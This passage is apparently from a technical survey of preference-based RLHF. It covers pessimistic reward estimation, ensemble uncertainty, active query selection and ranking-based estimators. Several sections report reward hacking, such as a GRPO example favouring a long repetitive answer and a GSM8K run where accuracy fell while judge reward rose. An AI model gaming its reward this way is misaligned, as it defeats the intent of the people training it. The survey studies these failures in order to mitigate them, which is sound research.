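Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of guarantee beyond linear rewards. Their method also combines an MLE with a worst-case search over a confidence set, and it can use a polynomial number of samples to learn any target policy that the data cover. They prove lower bounds showing that some coverage of the target policy is necessary.

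Zhu and colleagues show that pessimistic MLE is close to the best possible method for linear rewards. Across all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least order Λ√(d/n) if d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least of order dΛ² (Theorem 3.10).

The proof uses d/3 equally common prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, labellers often compare one response with a baseline, but compare another with the same baseline in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. The rarely compared response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the frequently compared one, independently for each prompt. With Λ = 10 and 10,000 comparisons per prompt, only 200 involve the rarely compared response, so the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14. No method can reliably find the better response if the reward gap between the two is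 much smaller than that.

The upper and lower bounds match in Λ, d and n, but only the upper bound contains 1/γ, where γ is the curvature constant. The lower bound lacks this term because its construction uses only small reward differences. Pessimistic MLE may therefore be far from optimal when the reward range is wide.

Zhu and colleagues also ran both methods on the four-action problem, with n between 10 and 500 and 100 repetitions at each sample size. The MLE converged in the Σ norm, but the greedy policy remained poor. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero. These sample sizes cover the range that the written proof of Theorem 3.9 leaves out. The problem was built to make the greedy policy fail, so the simulation does not show how often real data have such gaps.

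### Approximating pessimism in neural reward models

Pessimistic MLE requires a confidence set, which is easy to construct for a linear reward with fixed features but hard to construct for a neural network. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses pessimistic MLE in its theory but omits it from the implementation for this reason. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and point out that the KL penalty in InstructGPT also keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses pessimism and a KL penalty together.

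One approximation applies the linear formula to the features inside a neural reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses this way and also subtracts a reference vector. However, its covariance matrix describes the responses of the model before reinforcement learning, not the differences between compared responses. A response with typical features can therefore receive a small penalty even if labellers never compared it with anything similar.

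The most common approach is an ensemble, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. Researchers train several reward models from different random starting points and use the models' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose five reward models score response X at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, and all five score response Y at 3. The table shows three ways to combine the scores.

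| Rule | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.5 | 3 |

The mean favours X, while the two pessimistic rules favour Y. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, in which the pessimistic reward is

−β × log(average over the models of exp(−rᵢ/β)).

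For simplicity, β is set equal to the weight of the KL penalty. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to a variance rule, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For X with β = 1, this rule gives the 1.5 in the table, close to the exact value of 1.58. With β = 0.1, the exact value is 0.16, but the rule gives −21, far below the lowest score.

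The result also depends on how accurately a few models can measure uncertainty. Assuming normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues estimate that the variance calculated from five models is typically off by 71%. Reducing that error to 20% would take 51 models. Their paper explains what each rule assumes, but it has no experiments to show which one works best.

Ensembles and similar methods usually penalise the uncertainty in each response's reward separately, whereas pessimistic MLE penalises the uncertainty in a policy's average reward over prompts. Errors on different prompts can partly cancel in an average, so penalising each response separately is more cautious than the theorem requires.

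### Measured results

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself. The method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly generates several responses to a prompt, takes the one with the highest estimated reward, and lowers that reward relative to a reference policy's reward. Another term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the labellers' answers. PET searches for a reward model that fits the data but gives the optimised policy a low score, much like the worst-case step of pessimistic MLE.

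The team tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with human summaries, using one-billion-parameter models. They trained policies with PPO, and a larger language model judged each summary against the human one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

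Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the PET policy did well. The PET policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was 114.0, compared with 9.2 for the usual method, an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Moving far from the reference policy is therefore not harmful in itself if the reward model is pessimistic enough. But PET beat the usual method by only 0.6 percentage points on this measure. The gap was larger on a film review task, where an automatic scorer supplied both the preferences and the true reward. PET scored 98.3 on that task and the usual method scored 91.8.

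Other methods reduce the influence of uncertain rewards during policy training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a weighted uncertainty term from each reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and rates each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's mean.

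One paper gives an example in which four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good response 8 and a long, repetitive one 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO then assigns the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66, so training discourages the good response. The paper's own reward model also predicts an interval for each reward, and its method gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. The paper reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

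The coverage guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out data used to calibrate the intervals. Policy training changes the responses, so this assumption becomes less reliable as training continues. The reward model is also most likely to make large errors later in training.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Another weakness of ensembles is that their members can share errors, because they usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model. If all five models overrate long answers by 2 points, their mean is 2 points too high and their disagreement is zero. The lowest score and the variance penalty are then no better than the mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement reveals errors specific to individual judges but not an error that all judges share. It also cites earlier experiments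 by Eisenstein and colleagues in which using an ensemble did not remove shared errors.

Averaging can still help when errors differ between reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original model's responses, gains in the averaged reward carry over to the true reward. It also derives how fast averaging brings the two closer. An error shared by all the reward models limits how close they can get, however many models are averaged.

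*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case in which averaging failed in practice. A language model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average of four language models' judgments of whether its solutions were correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. The four evaluators came from different model families, so diversity alone did not prevent reward hacking. However, one of them was the model being trained, and the reward included no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment did not test the pessimistic rules.

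*RewardUQ* tested several methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the size and initialisation of the underlying model had the greatest effect on the quality of the estimates. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and the comparison suggests that many would have done better with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

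## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The greedy policy failed in the previous section because labellers had compared some pairs only once. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can request more comparisons of those pairs. But labels cost money, and the best way to use a limited number of them depends on the learner's goal.

### Three goals

If users see the responses while the system is still learning, the goal is low regret. Both responses in a comparison count towards regret, so comparing the best response with one that is worse by 4 adds 4 to the regret, however informative the human's answer is.

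If only paid labellers see the responses, the goal is usually a good final policy. The learner then has to find out which response is best, but not how bad the others are.

A developer may also want a reward model that is accurate across an entire fixed pool of prompts and responses. The reward gap between two poor responses then matters too, although it doesn't affect which policy is best.

### Asking where the uncertainty is greatest

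For a linear reward, the learner can compute how uncertain it is about a pair before anyone labels it. Let V be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over past comparisons, where xᵢ is the feature difference of pair i. (This is n times the comparison covariance Σ.) The uncertainty of a new pair with feature difference x is its length in the inverse-covariance norm,

√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

and the learner asks about the pair for which this is largest.

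Suppose the learner has seen 100 comparisons of pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature only, and one comparison of a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature only, so V = diag(100, 1). Another pair of the first kind scores √(1/100) = 0.1, while another of the second kind scores 1, so the learner asks about the second feature. One more comparison of that kind lowers its score to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and 99 of them lower it to 0.1.

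The same rule shrinks the confidence set fastest. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, and the volume of the confidence set is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. In the example, a comparison on the first feature raises the determinant from 100 to 101 and reduces the volume by 0.5%, while one on the second feature raises it from 100 to 200 and reduces the volume by 29%.

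D-optimal design plans all the comparisons in advance on the same principle. It chooses each pair's share of the budget to maximize the determinant of the resulting covariance Σ. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, xᵀΣ⁻¹x is then at most d, the number of features, for every pair in the pool. The average of this quantity, weighted by the shares, is always d, so if some pair exceeded d, moving some of the budget to it would raise the determinant.

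This ensures good coverage of the whole pool. If the baseline picks its responses from the pool, the coverage coefficient Λ from the previous section is at most √d for every policy that also picks from the pool. The greedy policy is then safe without pessimism. When items share no features, comparing all pairs equally often is a D-optimal design, which is consistent with that pattern's good performance in the earlier table.

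Comparisons chosen in advance cannot be selected based on how predictable their answers will be. The information in a comparison is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid at the reward difference between the two options. When that difference is large, the answer is predictable and the slope is small, so a learner that updates its reward estimate as it goes can avoid such pairs.

### Active preference optimisation

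Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use uncertainty to select both prompts and responses. They first show that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail, using an example with N prompts and two responses per prompt. The better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0) on all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining one. Under the true weights, the better response scores log(N − 1) higher on every prompt.

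With N = 10,000, the reward gap is 9.2, so the better response loses once in 10,000 comparisons. If the learner labels 500 prompts at random, there is a 90% chance that it never draws the unusual prompt and that the better response always wins. The MLE then puts all the weight on the first feature. The greedy policy picks the better response on 9,999 prompts, but it picks the worse one on the unusual prompt and loses 9.2 in reward there.

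Two comparisons would have been enough, one for each kind of prompt. If the better response wins both, the MLE with the same limit on the length of θ equals the true weights. Uncertainty-driven selection picks these two comparisons first, because after it picks a prompt of one kind, the other kind has the higher score.

The size of the loss depends on the measure of suboptimality. Das and colleagues use the worst prompt, whereas most of the theory averages over prompts, and the average loss in this example is only 0.0009. The theorem therefore shows that uniform sampling can miss a rare kind of prompt, but not that it produces a policy that is poor on average.

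Their algorithm, APO, repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty.
2. Choose the prompt whose pair has the greatest uncertainty overall, and ask a labeller to compare that pair.
3. Refit the reward by maximum likelihood.
4. Update the information matrix, weighting each past comparison by the slope of the sigmoid at its estimated reward difference.

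After T comparisons, APO averages its reward estimates from all rounds and, for each prompt, picks the response with the highest average. With high probability, its suboptimality on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(γT), where γ is the curvature constant, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of the limit on the length of θ.

The proof compares the learned policy's response with the best response to the same prompt. APO could have chosen this pair in any round, so its uncertainty was never greater than that of the pair APO did choose. Each choice with high uncertainty greatly increases the determinant of the information matrix, but the determinant's growth is limited. The squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs therefore sum to at most order d log T, before the correction for the slope, so their average shrinks roughly as 1/T.

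The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows as 1/γ, compared with 1/γ² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. For a reward range of 5, this reduces the factor from 22,600 to 150, but the factor still grows exponentially with the range.

For their language model experiments, Das and colleagues used a simpler version of APO that labels pairs in batches and leaves out the slope weights. Their first experiment used IMDb film reviews, a pool of 5,000 preference pairs and GPT-2. A sentiment classifier provided the preferences. The reward model was more accurate when trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose than on a random 40%. They then trained policies with PPO, using 10% of the pairs for APO and 40% for random selection. APO's policy won 60% of the comparisons between the two.

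Das and colleagues obtained the same 60:40 result on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with Gemma-2B as the language model and another reward model in place of the labellers. Each method used 2,000 comparisons. The 8,000 training pairs included 4,500 whose rewards differed by less than 1 and 1,000 whose rewards differed by more than 3. They chose this mix to make careful selection important, so the gain on an ordinary dataset could be smaller.

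### Optimism

Choosing the most uncertain pair can waste comparisons on responses that are clearly poor. An optimistic method instead tries responses whose reward could still be high given the data. The table lists three responses and their estimated rewards relative to response A.

| Response | Estimate | Margin of error | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
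| B | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

A learner that selects the most uncertain comparison with A picks C. An optimistic learner picks B, because B could be better than A but C could not. A pessimistic policy outputs A, which has the highest lower limit.

Optimism keeps regret low. If the margins are correct, the highest plausible value of the chosen option is at least the true value of the best option, so the loss from the choice is at most the width of the chosen option's plausible range. If the option is not good, the learner gets information that narrows that range.

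SI-CDB, the algorithm in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), takes the response with the highest estimated reward as the first in each comparison. To choose the second, it estimates each response's reward relative to the first, adds twice the amount by which the true value could exceed that estimate, and picks the response with the highest total. In the table, the first response is A. B scores −0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 and C scores −3 + 2 × 1 = −1, so the algorithm compares A with B.

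Deliberate exploration is not always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that greedy sampling has low regret when the objective includes a KL penalty.

### Query selection in control tasks

In robot control, the comparisons are between clips of behaviour, and many differences between clips do not affect which policy is best. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose which clips to compare from a fixed, unlabelled set. They train several reward functions and, for each, a value function that estimates long-term reward. They then ask for a comparison of the two clips for which two value functions' estimates of how much better one clip is than the other differ most.

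For example, suppose one value function assigns the two clips values of 10 and 4, and another assigns them 6 and 9. The first clip is ahead by 6 under one function and behind by 3 under the other, so the pair scores 9. If the second function assigned 15 and 9 instead, the first clip would be ahead by 6 under both, and the pair would score zero.

Yang and colleagues allowed only ten questions per task. On ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65.3, compared with 57.0 for the best earlier method. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, compared with 52.8.

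The researchers also tested the choice of questions on its own, training the policy the same way each time on seven Meta-World tasks. On average, random questions scored 58.1, questions chosen by disagreement between reward models scored 56.8, and OPRIDE's questions scored 83.5. More than half of the gain over random questions came from two tasks. On one of them, sweep, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and random questions scored 28.7, about the same as the 29.0 from training with a reward of zero everywhere. On another task, push, the zero reward scored 57.5 and OPRIDE only 59.1, so the fixed data accounted for nearly all of OPRIDE's performance.

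*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that starts with no data. The robot learns models of the reward, the physics and the long-term value, and plans actions with high predicted reward or high uncertainty in any of the three. When it asks for a comparison, it also favours clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Its average success rate over training on ten Meta-World tasks was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without any optimism. Removing optimism only from the choice of comparisons reduced the rate to 69.3%.

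Nabail and colleagues also prove a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the reward and the physics are smooth enough and errors in the value estimates accumulate slowly. The proof assumes Gaussian process models with accurate uncertainty estimates, whereas the experiments used neural network ensembles. The researchers acknowledge that the theory could make the role of preference learning more explicit. The experiments generated preferences from the simulator's true reward, so they did not test how well the method works with inconsistent human preferences.

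### Does a wide reward range require exponentially many comparisons?

Most guarantees for online learning from comparisons contain a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R. Two papers from 2025 remove it in different ways. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the factor as a real limitation of earlier algorithms, while *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) attributes it to loose analysis.

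Chen and colleagues point out that some algorithms always compare the current policy's response with one from a fixed reference policy. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 9 and 10. The first candidate loses to the reference once in 8,100 comparisons and the second once in 22,000, so telling them apart this way takes many thousands of comparisons. In a direct comparison, the better candidate wins 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are enough. A better analysis can't reduce the number of comparisons needed by an algorithm that never makes the direct one.

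The SE-POPO algorithm improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, the learner trains against a fixed opponent, with a bonus for policies that could have a high win rate against it. The resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage.

For example, suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward 10 higher than the opponent's, so it wins almost every time. If the learner finds a response whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of that, the new response wins at least 90% of the time, and its reward is at least log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 higher than the old opponent's. Repeating this for a few stages brings the opponent close to the best response. Differences in win rate then translate into differences in reward without an exponential factor. Chen and colleagues prove that about R stages are enough to reach a suboptimality of ε, using on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons in total,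 apart from logarithmic factors. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that the best policy is not too far from the reference policy.

They also tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of labellers. On held-out prompts, the trained model won 73.3% of comparisons with the starting model. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), an earlier method with an exponential bound, won 73.0%, and a method without deliberate exploration won 72.4%. We can't conclude much about the exponential factor from such small differences.

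A separate test compared two ways of forming training pairs. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model in 91.2% of comparisons when both responses in each pair came from the latest policy, and in 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The published average rewards for the third round are higher for the second option, but the paper's text describes the opposite, so the two entries are probably swapped.

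Lee and colleagues do not change the algorithm. Instead, they divide the rounds into two groups in the proof. In warm-up rounds, at least one pair is still very uncertain. The number of these rounds can be exponential in R, but it hardly grows with T. In all other rounds, the reward of the learned policy's response is within 1 of the best response's reward, so the slope of the sigmoid between these two responses is at least 0.197, however wide the full reward range is.

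The argument also relies on how their algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses comparisons. When choosing a pair, it maximises the squared uncertainty multiplied by the slope at the estimated reward difference, so it avoids pairs with predictable answers. APO uses the slope to weight past comparisons but not to score new pairs, so it may still choose a pair with a predictable answer.

With pairwise comparisons, the bound on M-AUPO's suboptimality is of order

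d/√(2T) + d² exp(3R)/T,

apart from logarithmic factors and powers of R. The first term is the leading one because it shrinks more slowly as T grows. It has no exponential factor, but the second term does. The table shows how many comparisons bring each term, and the SE-POPO bound, down to 0.1 when d = 10. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the powers of R that are missing from the formula, so it is only a rough guide.

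| R | M-AUPO, first term | M-AUPO, second term | SE-POPO, whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 400,000 | 130,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 3.3 billion | 78 million |
| 10 | 5,000 | 11 quadrillion | 10 billion |

Both papers bound the suboptimality of the final policy, but Chen and colleagues remove the exponential factor from the whole bound, while Lee and colleagues remove it only from the leading term. Lee and colleagues describe both results as improvements to the leading term, which understates Chen and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues' own result shows that the exponential factor need not affect the long-run rate, but the warm-up may still be long.

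The factor is therefore an artefact in the leading term for algorithms that can compare good responses with each other, but a real limitation for algorithms that keep comparing against a much weaker response. Chen and colleagues support the second claim with an informal argument, not a general lower bound.

The regret results so far resemble those of Lee and colleagues, who say that their technique also works for regret. Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound for general reward functions with an exponential factor only in a lower-order term, as does *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026). Zhang and colleagues object that SE-POPO uses a different kind of regret, based on win rates against an opponent. Its individual stages do, but its final theorem is about ordinary suboptimality.

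Das and colleagues believe the factor of 1/√γ in their bound is unavoidable because the bound concerns rewards and not win probabilities. SE-POPO and M-AUPO also have guarantees for rewards, so that reason is not sufficient. But exponentially many comparisons can be unavoidable when the goal is an accurate reward for every pair in a pool. If a prompt has only two responses and their rewards differ by 10, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 550,000 comparisons. If the pool also contains three responses spaced evenly between them, comparing only neighbours gives the same precision with about 5,700 comparisons.

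## Rankings of more than two options

Labellers can rank several responses to a prompt instead of only choosing the better of two. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so the ranking gives less information than 36 separate comparisons. How useful a ranking is depends on how the algorithm fits it, which responses it contains and how well people rank long lists.

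### Two ways to fit a reward to rankings

Zhu and colleagues compare two estimators. The full MLE applies maximum likelihood to whole rankings under the Plackett-Luce model. Rank-breaking splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model as if each pair were a separate comparison. InstructGPT's reward model used rank-breaking.

In the earlier example of three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett-Luce model gives the correct order a probability of 0.486. Rank-breaking instead multiplies the three pairwise probabilities, which gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. The results differ because the product treats the three comparisons as independent. Independent comparisons can form a cycle, such as response 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the two possible cycles have a total probability of 0.127 here. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so once it places 1 above 2 and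 2 above 3, it must also place 1 above 3. Rank-breaking still counts that third comparison as a new one.

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the totals produces rankings with the same probabilities as the Plackett-Luce model. This description makes the dependence between pairs easier to see, because two pairs that have a response in common also share its noise. If three responses are equally good, response 1 beats both of the others with probability 1/3, whereas two independent comparisons would give 1/4.

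Rank-breaking still converges to the true weights, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, response 1 comes before response 2 with probability 0.731, whatever other responses are in the list. The dependence between pairs from the same ranking affects only how fast the estimate converges and how uncertain it is.

### What the theorems show about longer rankings

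Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both estimators. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the full MLE (Theorem 4.1) is at most

C × √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²),

and the error of rank-breaking (Theorem 4.2) is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

Here n is the number of rankings. Both bounds use the norm of Σ + λI, where Σ now averages over all pairs in all rankings. The curvature constant γ is exp(−4LB) for the full MLE and 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)) for rank-breaking. The pessimistic method from the section on fixed data can use either estimate, and the resulting policy's suboptimality is at most the estimate's error bound times the coverage coefficient.

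With K = 4, LB = 1 and λ = 0, the bounds require about 8,400 times as many rankings for the full MLE as for rank-breaking to give the same guarantee. But Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the full MLE is probably loose. A factor such as K⁴ can arise when a proof bounds the noise in the gradient. Each ranking contributes one noise term per pair, and a worst-case argument allows all these terms to push the estimate in the same direction, although in reality they partly cancel.

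Theorem 4.3 avoids this problem by describing the limit of many rankings. Both estimates then have a normal distribution around the true weights. The covariance of the full MLE is the inverse of the Fisher information, the smallest that a regular estimator can achieve. For rank-breaking, it is

V = M⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] M⁻¹,

where M is the average curvature of the rank-breaking loss for one ranking and G is the gradient of that loss at the true weights. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal M and V would reduce to M⁻¹. Overlapping pairs make E[GGᵀ] larger.

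The published formula for the full MLE's information counts each pair of options twice. At K = 2, it would give the full MLE half the variance of rank-breaking, even though the two estimators are identical in that case. Once this is corrected, the theorem shows how many separate comparisons provide as much information as one ranking. The table assumes that all rewards are equal and that the options in each ranking or comparison are drawn at random from the same pool.

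| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full MLE | Worth with rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Rank-breaking therefore needs 6% more rankings than the full MLE at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9. Under these assumptions, the difference never exceeds a third, however long the rankings are. InstructGPT probably lost little efficiency by using rank-breaking.

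Treating the pairs as independent is more harmful when an algorithm also uses the uncertainty of its estimate. At K = 9, a standard error based on 36 independent pairs would be too small by a factor of 1.8. A pessimistic method that used it would be much less cautious than intended.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the estimators in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, using 10 to 500 rankings and three normally distributed features. Both estimates converged. The full MLE had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger at K = 9, as Theorem 4.3 predicts.

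### Independent comparisons within one ranking

Neither error bound improves with K. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a gain by using only pairs that have no response in common. A ranking of eight responses contains four such pairs, for example 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Their outcomes are independent under the Plackett-Luce model because the pairs share no noise. A ranking of K responses therefore provides K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. This count is conservative because it ignores 24 of the 28 pairs in a ranking of eight.

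Their algorithm supplies numerical rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning method. When its estimate of a behaviour's reward is too uncertain, the algorithm collects m comparisons between that behaviour and a fixed reference, and converts the win rate into a reward. With rankings, it can put several copies of both in the same list. If m = 100 and each list has K = 8 options, a list holds four copies of the behaviour and four of the reference, so 25 rankings replace 100 comparisons. The number of queries is roughly inversely proportional to K, until a single list is long enough to hold all m comparisons.

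Wang and colleagues warn that this gain might be an artefact of the Plackett-Luce model, which draws new noise for every copy of an option. A person who sees four copies of A and four of B would presumably prefer the same option each time, so the list would provide one answer rather than four.

Ranking different responses avoids the problem of copies, but the comparisons may still be dependent. A labeller who is impatient that day may favour the shorter response in every pair. The model does not include noise that affects the whole list, so it can overstate the value of a long ranking.

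### Choosing which options to rank

A learner can also choose the sets that labellers rank. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends D-optimal design from pairs to sets of K options. Each set contributes all of its pairs to the covariance.

The difficulty is the number of possible sets, about 17 trillion when choosing 10 out of 100 items. The DopeWolfe algorithm considers only a random sample of sets in each step. It computes the uncertainty of every pair of items once, scores each sampled set by adding up the uncertainties of its pairs, and moves some of the budget to the set with the highest score. For sets of three out of 100 items, 1,000 steps took about 27 minutes, although the design had usually converged after about 100 steps.

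The bound for this design also gets worse as K grows. Over all pairs of N items, the squared errors in the predicted reward differences add up to at most order N²K⁴d²/T after T rankings. In experiments on three question-answering datasets with simulated rankings, however, longer rankings led to fewer wrongly ordered pairs for the same T. With the real rankings that two of the datasets provide, the error also fell as K grew, both for DopeWolfe and for randomly chosen sets. But those rankings are fixed, so a longer list could not make a labeller less accurate.

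The proof builds on a theorem by Mukherjee and colleagues, whose learner chooses among given lists of K items. They bound the summed squared error within any list to order K⁶d²/T.

### M-AUPO and the first gain from larger sets

Lee and colleagues proved a guarantee that does improve with the size of the set. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, receives a random prompt in each round, selects up to K of the N possible responses and asks for a ranking of them. In the rank-breaking version, the score of a set S is

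f(S) = (1/|S|) × sum over pairs in S of slope × squared uncertainty,

where the slope is that of the sigmoid at the estimated reward difference and |S| is the number of responses in S. The algorithm starts with the best-scoring pair. It then keeps adding the response that increases the score most, and stops when the set has K responses or every remaining response would lower the score.

Suppose responses A and B have similar rewards, and slope times squared uncertainty is 1.0 for this pair. The set {A, B} then has a score of 1.0/2 = 0.5. Response C is clearly worse than both, so its comparisons are predictable and contribute 0.3 with A and 0.1 with B. Adding C would lower the score to 1.4/3 = 0.47, so the algorithm leaves it out. Response D contributes 0.3 with A and 0.4 with B, which raises the score to 1.7/3 = 0.57, so the algorithm adds it.

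If the slope were the same for every pair, adding a response could never lower this score. M-AUPO therefore stops adding responses before it reaches K only because some comparisons are too predictable.

If every set has K responses, the leading term of the suboptimality bound after T rounds is of order

d/√(KT).

When sets vary in size, the bound uses the average of 1/|S| in place of 1/K. The second term, which contains the exponential factor, does not depend on K with rank-breaking but has a factor of K⁴ with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood.

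The proof of the leading term compares the best response with the one that the learned policy would pick. M-AUPO could have selected just these two, so the set it did choose has a score at least as high as this pair's. Each round provides information of roughly K times the score, and the total over all rounds is at most of order d log T, as it was for single pairs in the previous section. The average score is therefore at most of order d/(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Its square root bounds the uncertainty about the pair, and multiplying by the size of the confidence set, of order √d, gives d/√(KT).

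Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case suboptimality below order d/(K√T). In their construction, each of the d weights is either plus or minus √(d/(8K²T)), and a response can have any feature vector of length 1. The best reward is the length of the weight vector, d/(K√(8T)). After T rankings the learner still cannot reliably identify the signs of the weights, so it loses a constant fraction of this reward. They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching when every set has K options, but the formulas differ by a factor of √K.

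The table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors and any exponential dependence on the reward range. T is the number of rankings, and the last column shows how each bound changes when K rises from 2 to 8 with T fixed.

| Result | Options to rank | Error measured | Order of the bound | Change from K = 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, full MLE | Fixed data | Suboptimality | K²√(d/T) | 16 times larger |
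| Mukherjee and colleagues | Learner chooses among given lists of K | Prediction error, worst list | K³d/√T | 64 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Learner chooses any K of N items | Prediction error, average pair | K²d/√T | 16 times larger |
| Lee and colleagues, upper bound | Learner chooses up to K of N responses | Suboptimality | d/√(KT) | Half as large |
| Lee and colleagues, lower bound | Learner chooses up to K of N responses | Suboptimality | d/(K√T) | A quarter as large |

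Lee and colleagues' table gives K³ for Thekumparampil and colleagues as well. The K² here comes from spreading the total squared error over all pairs of items.

Of the guarantees in the table, only M-AUPO's improves with K. The powers of K in the other bounds seem to come from the proofs, since the exact variances in the earlier table show that estimates become more accurate as rankings grow longer. The table does not show which algorithm is best, because the results measure different errors in different settings.

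In Lee and colleagues' simulation, with 100 responses and five features, M-AUPO's suboptimality after 200 rounds fell as K rose from 2 to 10. At K = 5, it was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with rank-breaking, while three other ways of choosing what to compare gave 0.07 to 0.17. To choose a set, the full-likelihood version has to approximate an average over possible rankings. This introduces errors that rank-breaking avoids, so rank-breaking's lower suboptimality does not contradict Theorem 4.3.

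They also tested M-AUPO on 5,000 prompts each from two question-answering datasets, TREC-DL, which has 100 answers per question, and Nectar, which has seven. They used 2,048 features from a language model, and a separate reward model provided the true rewards and the rankings. Larger sets again gave better results. At K = 3, M-AUPO's rescaled suboptimality after 20,000 rounds was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for the best alternatives.

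### Does a longer ranking save labour?

In these guarantees, a ranking of eight responses counts as one query, just like a comparison of two, but it takes the labeller more work. The labeller has to read all eight responses, and sorting them into an unknown order requires at least log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 binary judgements on average if every order is equally likely.

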